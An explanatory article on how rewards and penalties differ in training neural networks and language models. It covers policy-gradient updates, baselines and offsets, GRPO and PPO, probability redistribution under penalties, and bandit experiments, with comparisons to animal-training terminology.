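# Do penalties and rewards shape learned behavior differently in neural networks?

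## What counts as a reward and a penalty when a network is trained

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. Training changes these values in small steps to improve the function's outputs. When the outputs are moves in a game, or answers from a language model such as the one behind a chatbot, a developer can do this by raising the probability of wanted behavior or lowering the probability of unwanted behavior. These are commonly called reward and penalty, which invites comparison with training dogs and rats. It is hard to determine whether the two methods make a network behave differently, partly because researchers use "reward", "penalty" and "reinforcement" for several different things.

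### From scores to probabilities

Researchers call a network a policy when they treat it as a rule that gives each possible action or output a probability. The network first computes a raw score, called a logit, for each option, and the softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities. Suppose a model must name the capital of Australia and can answer only Canberra, Sydney or Melbourne, with logits of 2, 1 and 0. The softmax raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit, which gives 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and then divides each of these numbers by their total, 11.11. The model therefore answers Canberra 67% of the time, Sydney 24% and Melbourne 9%.

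The probabilities must always add up to one, so making "Sydney" less likely makes something else more likely. Much of the later argument concerns where that probability goes. Entropy measures how spread out the probabilities are. It is highest when all three cities are equally likely and zero when the model always gives the same answer.

A real language model makes this kind of choice each time it writes a token, which is a word or part of a word. It picks each token from a list of many thousands. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

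### The update, and why 0.3 can be a penalty

In reinforcement learning the model produces an output, a person or program gives that output a number (the reward), and a training step adjusts the parameters accordingly. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on this kind of training, boils the main family of methods down to a product of two things. One is the direction in which to move the parameters to make the sampled output more likely. The other is a number for how good the output was. If the number is positive, the step goes in that direction, and if it is negative, the step goes the opposite way. The classic version is REINFORCE, which Williams set out in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning* (1992):

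$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\,(r-b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)$$

Here θ stands for the parameters, α for the step size (always positive), x for the prompt, y for the output the model sampled and r for its reward. The last factor is the direction in which changing θ makes y more likely. The baseline b is a reference value that the algorithm subtracts from the reward. The difference r − b is called the advantage. A positive advantage gives a positive update, which raises the probability of the sampled output, and a negative advantage gives a negative update, which lowers it.

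If a grader scores summaries from 0 to 1 and the baseline is the recent average score of 0.5, a summary that scores 0.3 has an advantage of −0.2, so training makes it less likely even though its reward is positive. Earlier in training, when the average was 0.1, the same score would have had an advantage of +0.2, and training would have made the summary more likely. Similarly, if every reward is negative and the average is −3, an output with a reward of −1 becomes more likely. The sign of the reward therefore doesn't determine the direction of the update, and "penalty" is a useful term only if it means a signal that produces a negative update, whether or not the reward is below zero.

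The usual reason for subtracting a baseline, a typical reward, is to reduce noise, since updates based on a few samples vary a lot. Lambert notes that a baseline that does not depend on the sampled output leaves the average update unchanged. The probabilities of all possible outputs add up to one, so a constant applied to every output, weighted by how often the model produces each, cancels out. But changing the baseline can still reverse the direction of any single update.

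Adding or subtracting a constant, called an offset, from every reward doesn't change which answers are better than others, but without a baseline the choice of offset appears to matter. If right answers get 1 and wrong answers get 0, the wrong answers cause no update, so the model learns only from its successes. This is positive-only training. Subtracting 1 from every reward gives right answers 0 and wrong answers −1, so the model learns only from its failures, which is negative-only training.

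Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a widely used successor to REINFORCE, trains a second network to predict the reward and uses that prediction as the baseline. It also limits how far one batch of samples can move the policy. If the limit is 20%, PPO stops reinforcing a good token once its probability has risen by more than 20% since the model sampled it, and stops penalizing a bad token once its probability has fallen by more than 20%. The limit resets with each batch, so a recurring penalty can still make an output much less likely.

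PPO set-ups commonly include a "KL penalty", which penalizes the model for drifting away from a frozen copy of the starting model, whether or not its answer is bad. This can still affect whether an answer counts as rewarded or penalized, because subtracting the KL penalty from the reward may turn a small positive advantage into a negative one.

### Four common ways to train

The simplest method trains the model to imitate demonstrations, which are examples of the wanted output that come from outside the model. All updates are positive, and every token in a demonstration gets one. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on training a language model to solve mathematics problems, fits this method into the same formula as reinforcement learning by giving every demonstration a fixed weight of 1.

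Reinforcement learning with checkable answers suits mathematics and programming, where software can check whether an answer is correct. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) describes the typical arrangement, in which a correct response receives +1, an incorrect one receives −1, and every token in the response gets the same reward. A correct early step in a solution that later goes wrong therefore gets the same penalty as the mistake itself.

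Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, is an algorithm for this sort of training that *DeepSeekMath* introduced. It has no second network to supply the baseline. Instead the model answers the same question several times, and each answer's advantage is its reward minus the average of the group, divided by the group's standard deviation (a measure of how much the rewards vary):

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

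*COPO* (2025), a paper on a variant of GRPO, explains that answers scoring above the group average become more likely and answers scoring below it become less likely. Suppose the model tries a question eight times and gets it right twice. With rewards of 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If the reward for a wrong answer is −1 instead of 0, the average and standard deviation both change, but the advantages stay the same. Under GRPO, it therefore makes no difference whether a developer gives wrong answers no reward or a negative one.

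The size of a penalty depends heavily on how the rest of the group did. If only one of the eight attempts is right, it gets +2.65 and the seven failures get −0.38 each. If only one is wrong, it gets −2.65 and the seven right answers get +0.38 each. The heaviest penalties therefore fall on rare mistakes on questions the model usually gets right. If all eight attempts are wrong, every advantage is zero, so none of them is penalized. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025), which builds on GRPO, points out that the model learns nothing from such a group, apart from the effect of any term that ties it to its starting copy. Lambert describes the extra weight on lopsided groups as a bias that comes from dividing by the standard deviation, and a variant called Dr. GRPO leaves out that division. Adding the same amount to every reward still changes nothing in Dr. GRPO, but doubling the gap between the rewards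 for right and wrong answers now doubles the update.

Preference optimization uses pairs of outputs for the same prompt, one chosen and one rejected. Training raises the probability of the chosen output relative to the rejected one, so each pair combines something like a demonstration with a penalty. The best-known version, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), trains directly on the pairs without a separate reward model, and its loss function has some odd effects on the rejected outputs.

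These methods also differ in where their data comes from and how old it is. Training is on-policy when the current model has just produced the outputs, and off-policy when they come from another source or an older version of the model. In practice the distinction is slightly blurred, because developers often take several training steps on one batch, and after the first step the model is not quite the one that produced it. The distinction is important for penalties because an on-policy penalty discourages something the model currently does, while an off-policy penalty may keep discouraging an output the model has almost stopped producing.

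*DeepSeekMath* compared three ways of training the same model, which had 1.3 billion parameters. Two trained on correct answers only, one using stored answers from the starting model and the other using fresh answers from the model as it changed. They did about equally well early on, but fresh answers worked clearly better later, once the model had moved away from its starting point. The third method, GRPO, also penalizes poor answers, and it did better still on both mathematics benchmarks. The experiment cannot show how much of that last gain came from the penalties, because GRPO also varied the strength of each update with a score from a reward model, whereas positive-only training treated all correct answers alike.

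### Reinforcement and punishment in psychology

Psychologists classify consequences using terms that go back to B. F. Skinner's work in the 1930s. Casey, Naj-Oleari and colleagues (2021) give the standard definitions in *Dogs are more pessimistic if their owners use two or more aversive training methods*. Reinforcement makes a behavior more frequent, and punishment makes it less frequent. Either is called "positive" if it adds a stimulus and "negative" if it takes one away, regardless of whether the stimulus is good or bad. Combining the two distinctions gives four categories.

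| Category | What happens | Effect | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive reinforcement | A stimulus appears | Behavior more frequent | An owner gives a dog attention when it sits to greet people, and it sits more often |
| Negative reinforcement | A stimulus goes away | Behavior more frequent | A keeper retreats when a tiger acts aggressively, and the tiger does it more often |
| Positive punishment | A stimulus appears | Behavior rarer | An owner sprays a dog with water when it jumps up, and it jumps up less |
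| Negative punishment | A stimulus goes away | Behavior rarer | An owner withdraws attention when a dog jumps up, and it jumps up less |

The dog examples follow Casey and colleagues. The tiger example is based on a Copenhagen Zoo case in *Rethinking Negative Reinforcement in Zoo Animal Welfare*, where Heidenreich and Pedersen (2026) argue that distance from the keeper reinforced the aggression. They also complain that the everyday sense of "negative" may discourage trainers from using a procedure that can be useful.

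These categories can overlap. Casey and colleagues point out that the water spray punishes jumping up and, when it stops, also reinforces standing on four paws. *Working Dog Training for the Twenty-First Century* (2021), a review, mentions a continuing debate over whether to abandon the positive/negative distinction. In the experiments reported in *Medial prefrontal cortex suppresses reward-seeking behavior with risk of punishment* (2024), a neuroscience paper, a puff of air punished responding, but omitting an expected reward looked more like reinforcement for doing nothing than punishment for responding.

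Networks have a version of the same coupling. With a softmax, lowering the probability of one option raises the others, because the probabilities must sum to one. The split between adding and removing a stimulus has no obvious counterpart, since the network only receives a number. The closest thing to negative punishment is a reward that falls below the baseline, like the 0.3 above. The distinction between reinforcement and punishment carries over more easily, because psychologists define them by whether the behavior becomes more or less frequent afterward, and an update similarly makes an output more or less likely.

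Machine-learning papers use these words differently. In the title of Zhu and colleagues' paper, "negative reinforcement" means lowering the probability of wrong answers, which the paper calls "negative sample reinforcement". A psychologist would call that punishment. In psychology, negative reinforcement makes a behavior *more* frequent, so a reader who moves between the two literatures can get the result backwards. Williams uses "reinforcement" in a third sense, to mean the payoff number, whatever its sign. It is safest to use "reinforcement" and "punishment" only for animals and people, and "positive updates", "negative updates" and "penalties" for networks.

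### Three questions in one

With the terms sorted out, the question of whether penalties and rewards shape behavior differently breaks into three. One concerns the sign: does a negative update on a bad output do something different to the policy from a positive update on a good one, beyond pointing the other way? Another concerns the offset. If a developer adds the same constant to every reward, so that a scale from 0 to 1 becomes one from −1 to 0, the best behavior is usually still the best, but the network may take a different path toward it or get stuck somewhere else. (In tasks where the agent can choose when to stop, even the best behavior can change, because a longer episode collects the constant more times.)

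A penalty rules out one output without identifying a better one. Casey and colleagues include the same objection in their list of arguments against aversive dog training, that punishing an unwanted behavior does not by itself show the dog what its owner wants. If a network assigns equal probability to 1,000 possible answers and only one is correct, a demonstration of the correct answer provides about 10 bits of information, where a bit is the answer to one evenly balanced yes-or-no question. Marking a single attempt wrong leaves 999 candidates and provides about 0.0014 bits. With only two possible answers the difference disappears, because ruling out one identifies the other.

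Marking the model's own attempt "right" would provide the same 10 bits as the demonstration, but the model first has to produce the right answer by chance, which happens once in 1,000 tries. Part of the apparent weakness of penalties therefore comes from trial and error, and that part shrinks when the model already has a decent idea of the answer.

Experiments rarely vary only one of these factors. A team that compares demonstrations of good answers with penalties for bad ones changes both the direction of the update and the amount of information. The team usually changes the source of the data too, because people or another model wrote the demonstrations, while the model under training produced the failures. If the resulting models behave differently, any of the three changes could be the reason.

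## Mathematical analysis: what one reward and one penalty do to output probabilities

Mathematical analysis can easily separate the direction of an update from the information it carries, which is hard to do in experiments. We fix one prompt and one sampled output, and change only the sign of the advantage.

### The softmax update

The REINFORCE update moves the parameters in the direction that makes the sampled output's log-probability larger. If s is the sampled output and z stands for the logits, the softmax gives

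$$\log \pi_s = z_s - \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$$

Raising the sampled output's own logit increases the first term one for one. Raising any logit, including that one, also increases the term being subtracted, at a rate equal to that output's current probability. The slope of log π_s with respect to logit i is therefore 1 − π_i for the sampled output and −π_i for every other output. Multiplying by the step size and the advantage gives the change in each logit:

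$$\Delta z_i = \alpha\,(r-b)\,\big(\mathbf{1}[i=s]-\pi_i\big)$$

The bold 1 equals one for the sampled output and zero for the rest. Lecture slides from the University of Edinburgh give this rule for choosing between slot machines, and *Entropy Polarity in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2026) gives the same rule for a language model choosing its next token.

Suppose a model has three possible outputs, A, B and C, with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. The step size is 1, which is far larger than in real training but makes the effects easy to see. A reward is an advantage of +1, and a penalty is an advantage of −1.

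| Update | Change in logits (A, B, C) | New probabilities (A, B, C) | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0, 0, 0 | 60%, 30%, 10% | 1.30 bits |
| Reward A | +0.4, −0.3, −0.1 | 74.1%, 18.4%, 7.5% | 1.05 bits |
| Penalize A | −0.4, +0.3, +0.1 | 43.8%, 44.1%, 12.0% | 1.41 bits |
| Reward C | −0.6, −0.3, +0.9 | 41.3%, 27.9%, 30.8% | 1.56 bits |
| Penalize C | +0.6, +0.3, −0.9 | 71.0%, 26.3%, 2.6% | 1.00 bits |

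A reward and a penalty on the same output change the logits by equal and opposite amounts, but they differ in where the probability goes. A reward for A moves probability to A, whereas a penalty on A moves it to B and C without indicating which of them is better. Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) write in *Don't Let Gains FADE*, a study of how to weight successes and failures, that pushing a token down "frees mass with no target".

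### Where the freed probability goes

Penalizing one output raises the logit of every other output in proportion to its current probability. If B is three times as likely as C, penalizing A raises B's logit three times as much as C's. Zhu and colleagues describe this as redistribution guided by the model's prior beliefs, and they consider it an advantage of penalties because a good model's second choice is often right.

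Penalizing C also raises A's probability relative to B's. Removing C and rescaling the other probabilities would leave A twice as likely as B, but in the table A ends up 2.7 times as likely. B even loses probability, falling from 30% to 26.3%, although its logit rises. A textbook chapter on a McGill University course page (2022) says that the actions not selected move in the opposite direction to the selected one. That is true of the logits but not always of the probabilities, because an output gains probability only if its logit rises by more than the probability-weighted average change across all logits.

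*A Gradient Perspective on RLVR Stability and Winner Advantage Policy Optimization* (YSS, Ren and colleagues, 2026) turns this into a simple test for small steps. After a penalty, an unsampled output becomes more likely if its probability plus that of the penalized output exceeds the sum of all the squared probabilities, which in the example is 0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.46. Penalizing C therefore raises A (0.6 + 0.1 = 0.7) and lowers B (0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4). Rewards reverse the test, so rewarding one unlikely output can slightly raise another. With a step size of 0.1, rewarding C raises B from 30% to about 30.2%, an effect that the larger step in the table hides.

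The same sum roughly predicts how entropy changes. Penalizing an output whose probability is above the sum tends to flatten the distribution, and penalizing one below it tends to make the distribution more peaked. Rewards do the opposite. *BAPO* (2025), a paper on stabilizing training with older data, derives the same pattern with a slightly different calculation. YSS and colleagues also tested it by training a 3-billion-parameter language model on one kind of update at a time. Entropy rose when they penalized likely tokens or rewarded unlikely ones, and fell in the other two cases. A penalty on an unlikely output can therefore narrow a model's behavior as much as a reward for its most likely one. The common idea that rewards narrow behavior and penalties keep it varied generally holds only for likely outputs.

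In a real language model, a penalty on an answer applies to all its tokens, each of which has its own softmax. If the model gave a token a 99% probability, the penalty barely changes that probability, because the token's own logit moves by only 0.01 times the step size. Zhu and colleagues point out that this protects ordinary grammar and common phrases that happen to occur in wrong answers. Because all the logits depend on shared parameters, an update to one answer also changes the model's response to similar prompts.

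### Why an offset cancels on average

Suppose a developer adds 1 to every reward and leaves the baseline alone. Each sampled output now gets an extra push upward, whatever its quality. In the example, the model samples A 60% of the time, B 30% and C 10%, so the average extra push on A's logit is

$$0.6\times(+0.4)+0.3\times(-0.6)+0.1\times(-0.6)=0$$

The pushes on B and C also average to zero. A likely output gets many small upward pushes, one each time the model samples it, while an unlikely output gets a few large ones. In both cases, the downward pushes from samples of other outputs exactly cancel the upward ones.

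The proof for any network takes one line. The average of ∇log π over the model's own outputs, weighted by their probabilities, is

$$\sum_y \pi_\theta(y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)=\sum_y \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y)=\nabla_\theta 1=0$$

The middle step uses the rule that the slope of a quantity's logarithm is the quantity's slope divided by its value. The last step holds because the probabilities add up to one however the parameters change. Multiplying every term by the same constant still gives zero. These results hold for a network of any size and any arrangement of parameters.

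GRPO's group average is a slight exception because it includes the reward of the answer it is compared with. With eight answers per question, and ignoring the division by the standard deviation, this shrinks the average update by one eighth without changing its direction.

*Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) explains that the gradient estimate is unbiased when averaged over batches collected by the current policy, but any one finite batch can differ from the true gradient. For example, if a batch contains only three samples of B, an offset of +1 raises B's probability three times, and nothing in the batch cancels those increases.

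### Successes and failures push in the same direction

Let p be the model's solve rate on a question, meaning the total probability of all its correct answers, and let q = 1 − p be its failure rate. Zhu and colleagues split the usual training objective into a part that rewards correct answers, which raises p, and a part that penalizes incorrect ones, which lowers q. Any change that raises p lowers q by the same amount, so the two parts are the same objective apart from a constant.

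This also holds for the updates. Let g_S be the average of ∇log π over correct answers and g_F the average over incorrect ones. Since the average over all answers is zero, p·g_S + q·g_F = 0, and therefore

$$p\,g_S=-q\,g_F=\nabla p$$

The solve rate times the average push toward a success equals the failure rate times the average push away from a failure. Both products point in the direction that raises the solve rate fastest. Decugis and colleagues use this equality to compare more than twenty ways of weighting successes and failures.

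Suppose A is the correct answer in the example. Under positive-only training, the model samples A 60% of the time and gets a reward, so the average change in the logits is 0.6 times (+0.4, −0.3, −0.1), or (+0.24, −0.18, −0.06). Under negative-only training, it gets a penalty when it samples B or C:

$$0.3\times(+0.6,-0.7,+0.1)+0.1\times(+0.6,+0.3,-0.9)=(+0.24,-0.18,-0.06)$$

Penalties on B and C, combined in the right proportions, change the logits in exactly the same direction as a reward on A. A penalty on B alone also raises C's logit, and a penalty on C alone also raises B's.

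Penalties can do this without ever identifying a right answer because a correct answer is never penalized, so every failure raises its logit slightly. In the earlier case of 1,000 equally likely answers, one correct sample raises the correct answer's logit by 0.999 but occurs on average once in 1,000 tries. Each of the other 999 tries is a failure that raises it by 0.001, so rewards and penalties raise the logit by the same amount on average. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) uses the penalty side of this result to show that groups in which every attempt fails still carry useful information, although GRPO learns nothing from them. A fixed penalty on such groups raises, on average, the chance that at least one attempt in a group succeeds.

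Because of this equality, changing the balance between rewards and penalties changes the size of the average update but not its direction. If successes get weight w_S and failures get weight w_F, the average update is (w_S + w_F)∇p. Zhu and colleagues proposed a method that gives successes a weight of 0.1 and failures a weight of 1, so its average update is 1.1∇p, compared with 2∇p when both weights are 1. On average, this is equivalent to ordinary training with a step 55% as long.

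A weighting that depends on the solve rate favors some questions over others. *RL2ML* (2026) shows that averaging only over the successful samples maximizes the logarithm of the solve rate, whose gradient is ∇p/p. A question with a 10% solve rate then gets nine times the weight of one with a 90% solve rate. By the same equality, averaging only over the failed samples gives ∇p/(1 − p), and the 90% question gets nine times the weight of the 10% one. An experiment that normalizes in this way therefore compares an emphasis on hard questions with an emphasis on easy ones, as well as rewards with penalties. YSS and colleagues avoid the more extreme weights by dividing by the total number of attempts, which gives their positive-only method a factor of 1 − p.

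### What could still make the results differ

In practice, training with rewards produces different models than training with penalties. If the two have the same average gradient, any lasting difference must come from something the average leaves out. The possible sources are finite samples, the optimizer, outputs that the current policy did not produce, and the limits of the network.

The most obvious difference comes from finite samples. Suppose C is correct, with its 10% probability, and the model makes eight attempts. There is a 43% chance that all of them fail, in which case positive-only training does nothing. Negative-only training still has wrong answers to penalize, but a single penalty on A moves most of the freed probability to B, which is also wrong. In this example, the total variance of the logit changes from a single sample is 0.11 for positive-only training and 0.40 for negative-only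 training. Using a baseline equal to the solve rate lowers it to 0.09.

Decugis and colleagues show that using the solve rate as the baseline minimizes the noise only if successes and failures move the parameters about equally strongly. Language models' failed answers are often longer and contain less likely tokens, so they tend to move the parameters more, and the solve rate is usually not quite the best baseline. The difference is modest, because the solve rate stays within about 10% of the optimum until the squared size of the update from one kind of answer is nearly twice that from the other. Failures that are 1.4 times as long, with 1.35 times the effect per token, would reach that ratio.

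Each update changes what the model samples next, so noise also accumulates. *Beyond variance reduction* (Chung, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) found that two baselines with the same average gradient and variance can still lead to different final policies, because a low baseline makes the agent commit early to whatever it tried first.

Even with perfect averages, the equality holds only for the slope at the current parameters. When A is correct and the step size is 1, which is large, one round of positive-only training raises A's probability from 60% to an average of 68.5%, while one round of negative-only training raises it to an average of 67.3%. This gap shrinks quickly with smaller steps. Adam, the usual optimizer, is a bigger concern because it rescales the step for each parameter separately. Decugis and colleagues argue that this can shift the probability of tokens the model never samples.

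The equality holds for any network, but a network's limited capacity affects what the other differences lead to. A network with unlimited capacity could eventually learn every question, whatever the weighting. In a real network, learning one question can interfere with another, so noise spreads between questions and their relative weights matter.

### When the samples do not match the policy

The proof that offsets cancel assumes that the model's outputs come from exactly the policy being trained. If they come from some other distribution μ, an offset of c changes the logits on average by

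$$\Delta z_i=\alpha\,c\,(\mu_i-\pi_i)$$

A positive offset pulls the policy toward whatever produced the samples, and a negative offset pushes it away.

This happens even in training that people call on-policy. Text-generation software often samples only from the most probable tokens, to avoid strange outputs, while the training step uses the full distribution. Suppose the software never samples C and picks A two thirds of the time and B one third. With A correct, positive-only training now changes the logits of A, B and C on average by (+0.27, −0.20, −0.07), and negative-only training by (+0.20, −0.23, +0.03). Rewards therefore lower C's logit and penalties raise it, even though C is never sampled.

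Wang, Steeves and Liu (2026) prove in *A Sign Law for Entropy Drift under Sampler Mismatch in RLVR* that under this kind of truncated sampling, a positive offset lowers entropy and a negative one raises it, at least for small steps. The directions reverse if the sampling is more random than the policy. In their tests on a 2-billion-parameter language model, the trend in entropy changed in proportion to the offset with truncated sampling and was indistinguishable from flat with exact sampling.

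Their experiments also show how an offset can appear by accident. About 30% of the model's responses hit the length limit. Counting these as failures gave long responses negative advantages. Because each token contributes to the update, the total advantage across tokens was negative even though the responses' advantages summed to zero, and entropy rose. Excluding those responses from the update, while still counting them in the baseline, made the total positive, and entropy fell. With exact sampling, excluding them made almost no difference.

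The usual correction for mismatched samples, which weights each token by the ratio of its two probabilities, left 98% of the drift. In the three-output example, this is because the ratio is 0.9 for both A and B, so the weighting shrinks every update slightly but cannot replace the missing samples of C. Applying the same truncation in the training step removes the drift. In a model with 9 billion parameters, this correction raised accuracy on held-out problems by 8.8 percentage points after ten training steps, compared with leaving the mismatch uncorrected. Choosing a baseline that made the overall advantage zero raised it by 8.2 points. Neither change helped under exact sampling, which is good evidence that the mismatch was the cause.

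### Probability and log-probability

Truncated sampling is a mild mismatch. A more serious one arises when a developer penalizes stored outputs, because the objective itself changes.

On-policy training against bad outputs lowers their total *probability*. Each update uses the gradient of an output's log-probability, but the model samples that output in proportion to its probability, and multiplying this probability by the gradient of the log-probability gives the gradient of the probability. Training on a fixed list of bad outputs lowers their *log-probability*, because each output appears equally often in training however unlikely it has become.

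For an output with probability π, a penalty on the log-probability lowers the output's logit by 1 − π times the step size. A penalty on the probability lowers it by π(1 − π) times the step size. When π is 10%, these multipliers are 0.9 and 0.09. When π is 0.1%, they are 0.999 and about 0.001. As π approaches 0, the first multiplier approaches 1 and the second approaches 0, so only the log-probability penalty keeps lowering the logit of an output that is already very unlikely by a substantial amount.

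Rewards and penalties act asymmetrically because log-probability has an upper limit but no lower one. The upper limit is zero, reached when the output is certain, so rewards for a stored demonstration weaken as the model learns it. Penalties can always lower the log-probability further, and a drop in probability from one in 1,000 to one in 10,000 lowers it by as much as a drop from one in 10 to one in 100.

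Zhu and colleagues analyze an objective that contains the probability π itself, so the push on a sampled token has an extra factor of π. Individual updates in plain REINFORCE lack this factor, and on-policy training introduces it only through how often each output is sampled. PPO and GRPO divide the output's current probability by its probability when it was sampled. The factor cancels for a fresh sample, but for an older one the push weakens as the output becomes less likely, even before the limit on the size of the change takes effect.

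Repeating the penalty on C shows what happens without this brake:

| Penalties on C | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| 1 | 71.0% | 26.3% | 2.6% |
| 2 | 80.4% | 19.0% | 0.6% |
| 3 | 88.5% | 11.4% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 97.6% | 2.4% | below 0.1% |

By the third penalty, C has almost no probability left to lose, but B still loses nearly eight percentage points. Five penalties on C, a rare output, nearly eliminate B, which was never penalized. If the model had to produce C before each penalty, with no other updates in between, it would need about 10 attempts for the first penalty, 38 more for the second and 180 more for the third.

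*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (Ren, 2025), a doctoral thesis, shows that in a simplified model, penalizing an output always lowers its probability and always raises that of the most likely remaining output. Ren calls this the squeezing effect. It tends to be worse when the distribution is already peaked and when the penalized output was already unlikely, as stored failures from another model often are. Ren also reports the effect in preference training on stored pairs.

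On-policy sampling reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. *STARE* (2026), a paper on keeping entropy stable, notes that a model sampling from its own policy draws likely tokens more often than unlikely ones, and YSS and colleagues confirmed this in three language models. But a long answer contains thousands of tokens, so some unlikely ones are bound to appear. If the answer is wrong, they all get the penalty.

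Pairing a penalty with a reward of equal size also helps prevent the squeeze. Rewarding B and penalizing C on the same prompt changes the logits by (0, +1, −1), because the side effects on A cancel. The reward directs the probability taken from C toward B. But Ren notes that in a language model, the side effects cancel completely only while the two answers share the same preceding text. Once their wording diverges, the reward and the penalty apply to different softmax distributions, and the squeeze can return.

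## Bandit and game experiments: adding a constant to every reward

When a model trains on its own fresh samples, adding a constant to every reward leaves the average update unchanged. But an agent takes one noisy step at a time, and each step changes what it tries next. Researchers have studied the effects on small problems where they know the best behavior in advance. The simplest such problem is a bandit, in which an agent repeatedly picks one of a few "arms", like the levers of slot machines, and receives that arm's reward.

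Offsets affect two families of algorithms for different reasons. Policy-gradient methods such as REINFORCE adjust the probabilities of actions directly. Value-based methods predict how much reward will follow each action and usually take the action with the highest prediction.

### A bandit with two arms

Chung and colleagues analyzed a bandit with one arm that always pays 1 and another that always pays 0. Let p be the probability of picking the better arm. The agent has a single parameter θ, the logarithm of the odds p/(1 − p), so θ = 0 means p = 50% and a larger θ means a larger p. Most of their results concern natural policy gradient, a variant of REINFORCE that rescales each update to compensate for the way the softmax flattens out near 0% and 100%. Before multiplying by the step size, the change in θ is

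$$g=\begin{cases}\dfrac{1-b}{p} & \text{after picking the better arm}\\[2ex] \dfrac{b}{1-p} & \text{after picking the worse arm}\end{cases}$$

where b is the baseline. Weighting each case by its probability gives (1 − b) + b = 1, so the average doesn't depend on the baseline. The individual updates do. The table gives them for p = 50%, along with the pair of rewards that would produce the same updates without a baseline.

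| Baseline | Equivalent rewards (better, worse) | Change in θ after better arm | Change in θ after worse arm | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2, 1 | +4 | −2 | +1 | 9 |
| 0 | 1, 0 | +2 | 0 | +1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5, −0.5 | +1 | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0, −1 | 0 | +2 | +1 | 1 |
| 2 | −1, −2 | −2 | +4 | +1 | 9 |

In the middle three rows, no update goes the wrong way. These rows include positive-only training (baseline 0) and negative-only training (baseline 1), so either would work here. A large enough offset, however, rewards the worse arm or penalizes the better one. A baseline of −1 makes whichever arm the agent picks more likely, which Chung and colleagues call committal, while a baseline of 2 makes it less likely, which they call non-committal. The updates in the two cases have the same average and variance, the quantities that standard optimization theory uses to predict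 how training will go.

They ran this bandit 100 times for 200 steps at each of three step sizes, with a baseline of −1. The agent committed to the worse arm in 5%, 14% and 22% of runs, from the smallest step size to the largest.

They also proved that these failures can be permanent. With any fixed baseline below zero and any fixed step size, the agent has a positive probability of picking the worse arm at every step (Proposition 1). Each pull of the worse arm lowers θ by at least a fixed amount, so the better arm's probability soon shrinks by a roughly constant factor each time. If that probability is 10% and halves with every pull of the worse arm, the chance of never picking the better arm again is 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.975 × ..., or about 81%.

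If the agent starts at θ₀ ≤ 0, the probability of being trapped from the first step is at least

$$(1-e^{\theta_0})\,(1-e^{\theta_0+\alpha b})^{-1/(\alpha b)}$$

where α is the step size. With θ₀ = −1 (p = 27%) and a baseline of −1, this gives at least 1% for a step size of 0.1 and at least 38% for a step size of 0.5.

### Why the sign of the shift matters

To separate commitment from noise, Chung and colleagues measured each baseline relative to the one that minimizes the variance of the updates, which in this bandit is 1 − p. If the baseline is 1 − p + ε, θ changes by 1 − ε/p after pulling the better arm and by 1 + ε/(1 − p) after pulling the worse one. Shifting the baseline by +ε or −ε gives updates with the same variance.

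When the agent has almost settled on the worse arm, p is close to 0 and each further pull of that arm changes θ by about 1 + ε. If ε is −0.5, the change is +0.5 and the agent moves back toward the better arm. If ε is −1.5, the change is −0.5 and the agent favors the worse arm even more. When the agent has almost settled on the better arm, each pull changes θ by about 1 − ε, so an ε of +1.5 drives it toward the worse arm. A very low baseline therefore keeps the agent on whichever arm it has almost settled on, while a very high one pushes it away from that arm.

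Proposition 2 in the paper shows that the agent may converge to the worse arm when ε is below −1, and that it converges in probability to the better arm when ε is between −1 and 1. For ε of 1 or more, the proof shows only that θ eventually exceeds any given level, and it may fall back afterwards. So a high baseline can also impair learning, but the agent can recover.

With two arms, an agent that uses the baseline with the least variance always learns to pick the better arm. Chung and colleagues found that this isn't guaranteed with three arms, which pay 1, 0.7 and 0. In their main experiment, the starting policy picked the best arm only 0.6% of the time, the middle arm 12% and the worst arm 88%. The baseline with the least variance can then be below 0.7, so pulling the middle arm gives a positive update, and the agent may commit to that arm before it has tried the best one often enough.

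A baseline between 0.7 and 1 avoids this because only the best arm gets a positive update, and penalties on the other two also make the best arm more likely. Chung and colleagues prove that such a baseline leads to the best arm with probability 1 despite its higher variance, whereas the minimum-variance baseline can fail. In 15 simulated runs per setting, some agents ended on the middle arm with the minimum-variance baseline or a baseline 0.5 lower, but none did with a baseline 0.5 higher.

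This result is a strong counterexample to the idea that baselines matter only because they reduce noise, but it depends partly on the unfavorable start. When all three arms began with equal probability, the minimum-variance baseline did very well, although the low baseline still produced some failures. Small step sizes also weakened the effect.

The agent's commitment to an arm becomes permanent because its policy also decides which data it collects. Chung and colleagues prove that natural policy gradient converges with any bounded baseline if a separate rule keeps sampling every arm often enough and the updates correct for the difference between that rule and the policy. For example, the agent could pick an arm at random 10% of the time.

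### How fast is too fast?

*The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (Mei et al., 2023) compares algorithms using a measure called the committal rate. It describes how quickly the combined probability of all other actions shrinks if an agent happens to sample the same action at every step. The rate is 1 if that probability shrinks like 1/t, where t is the number of steps, and 2 if it shrinks like 1/t².

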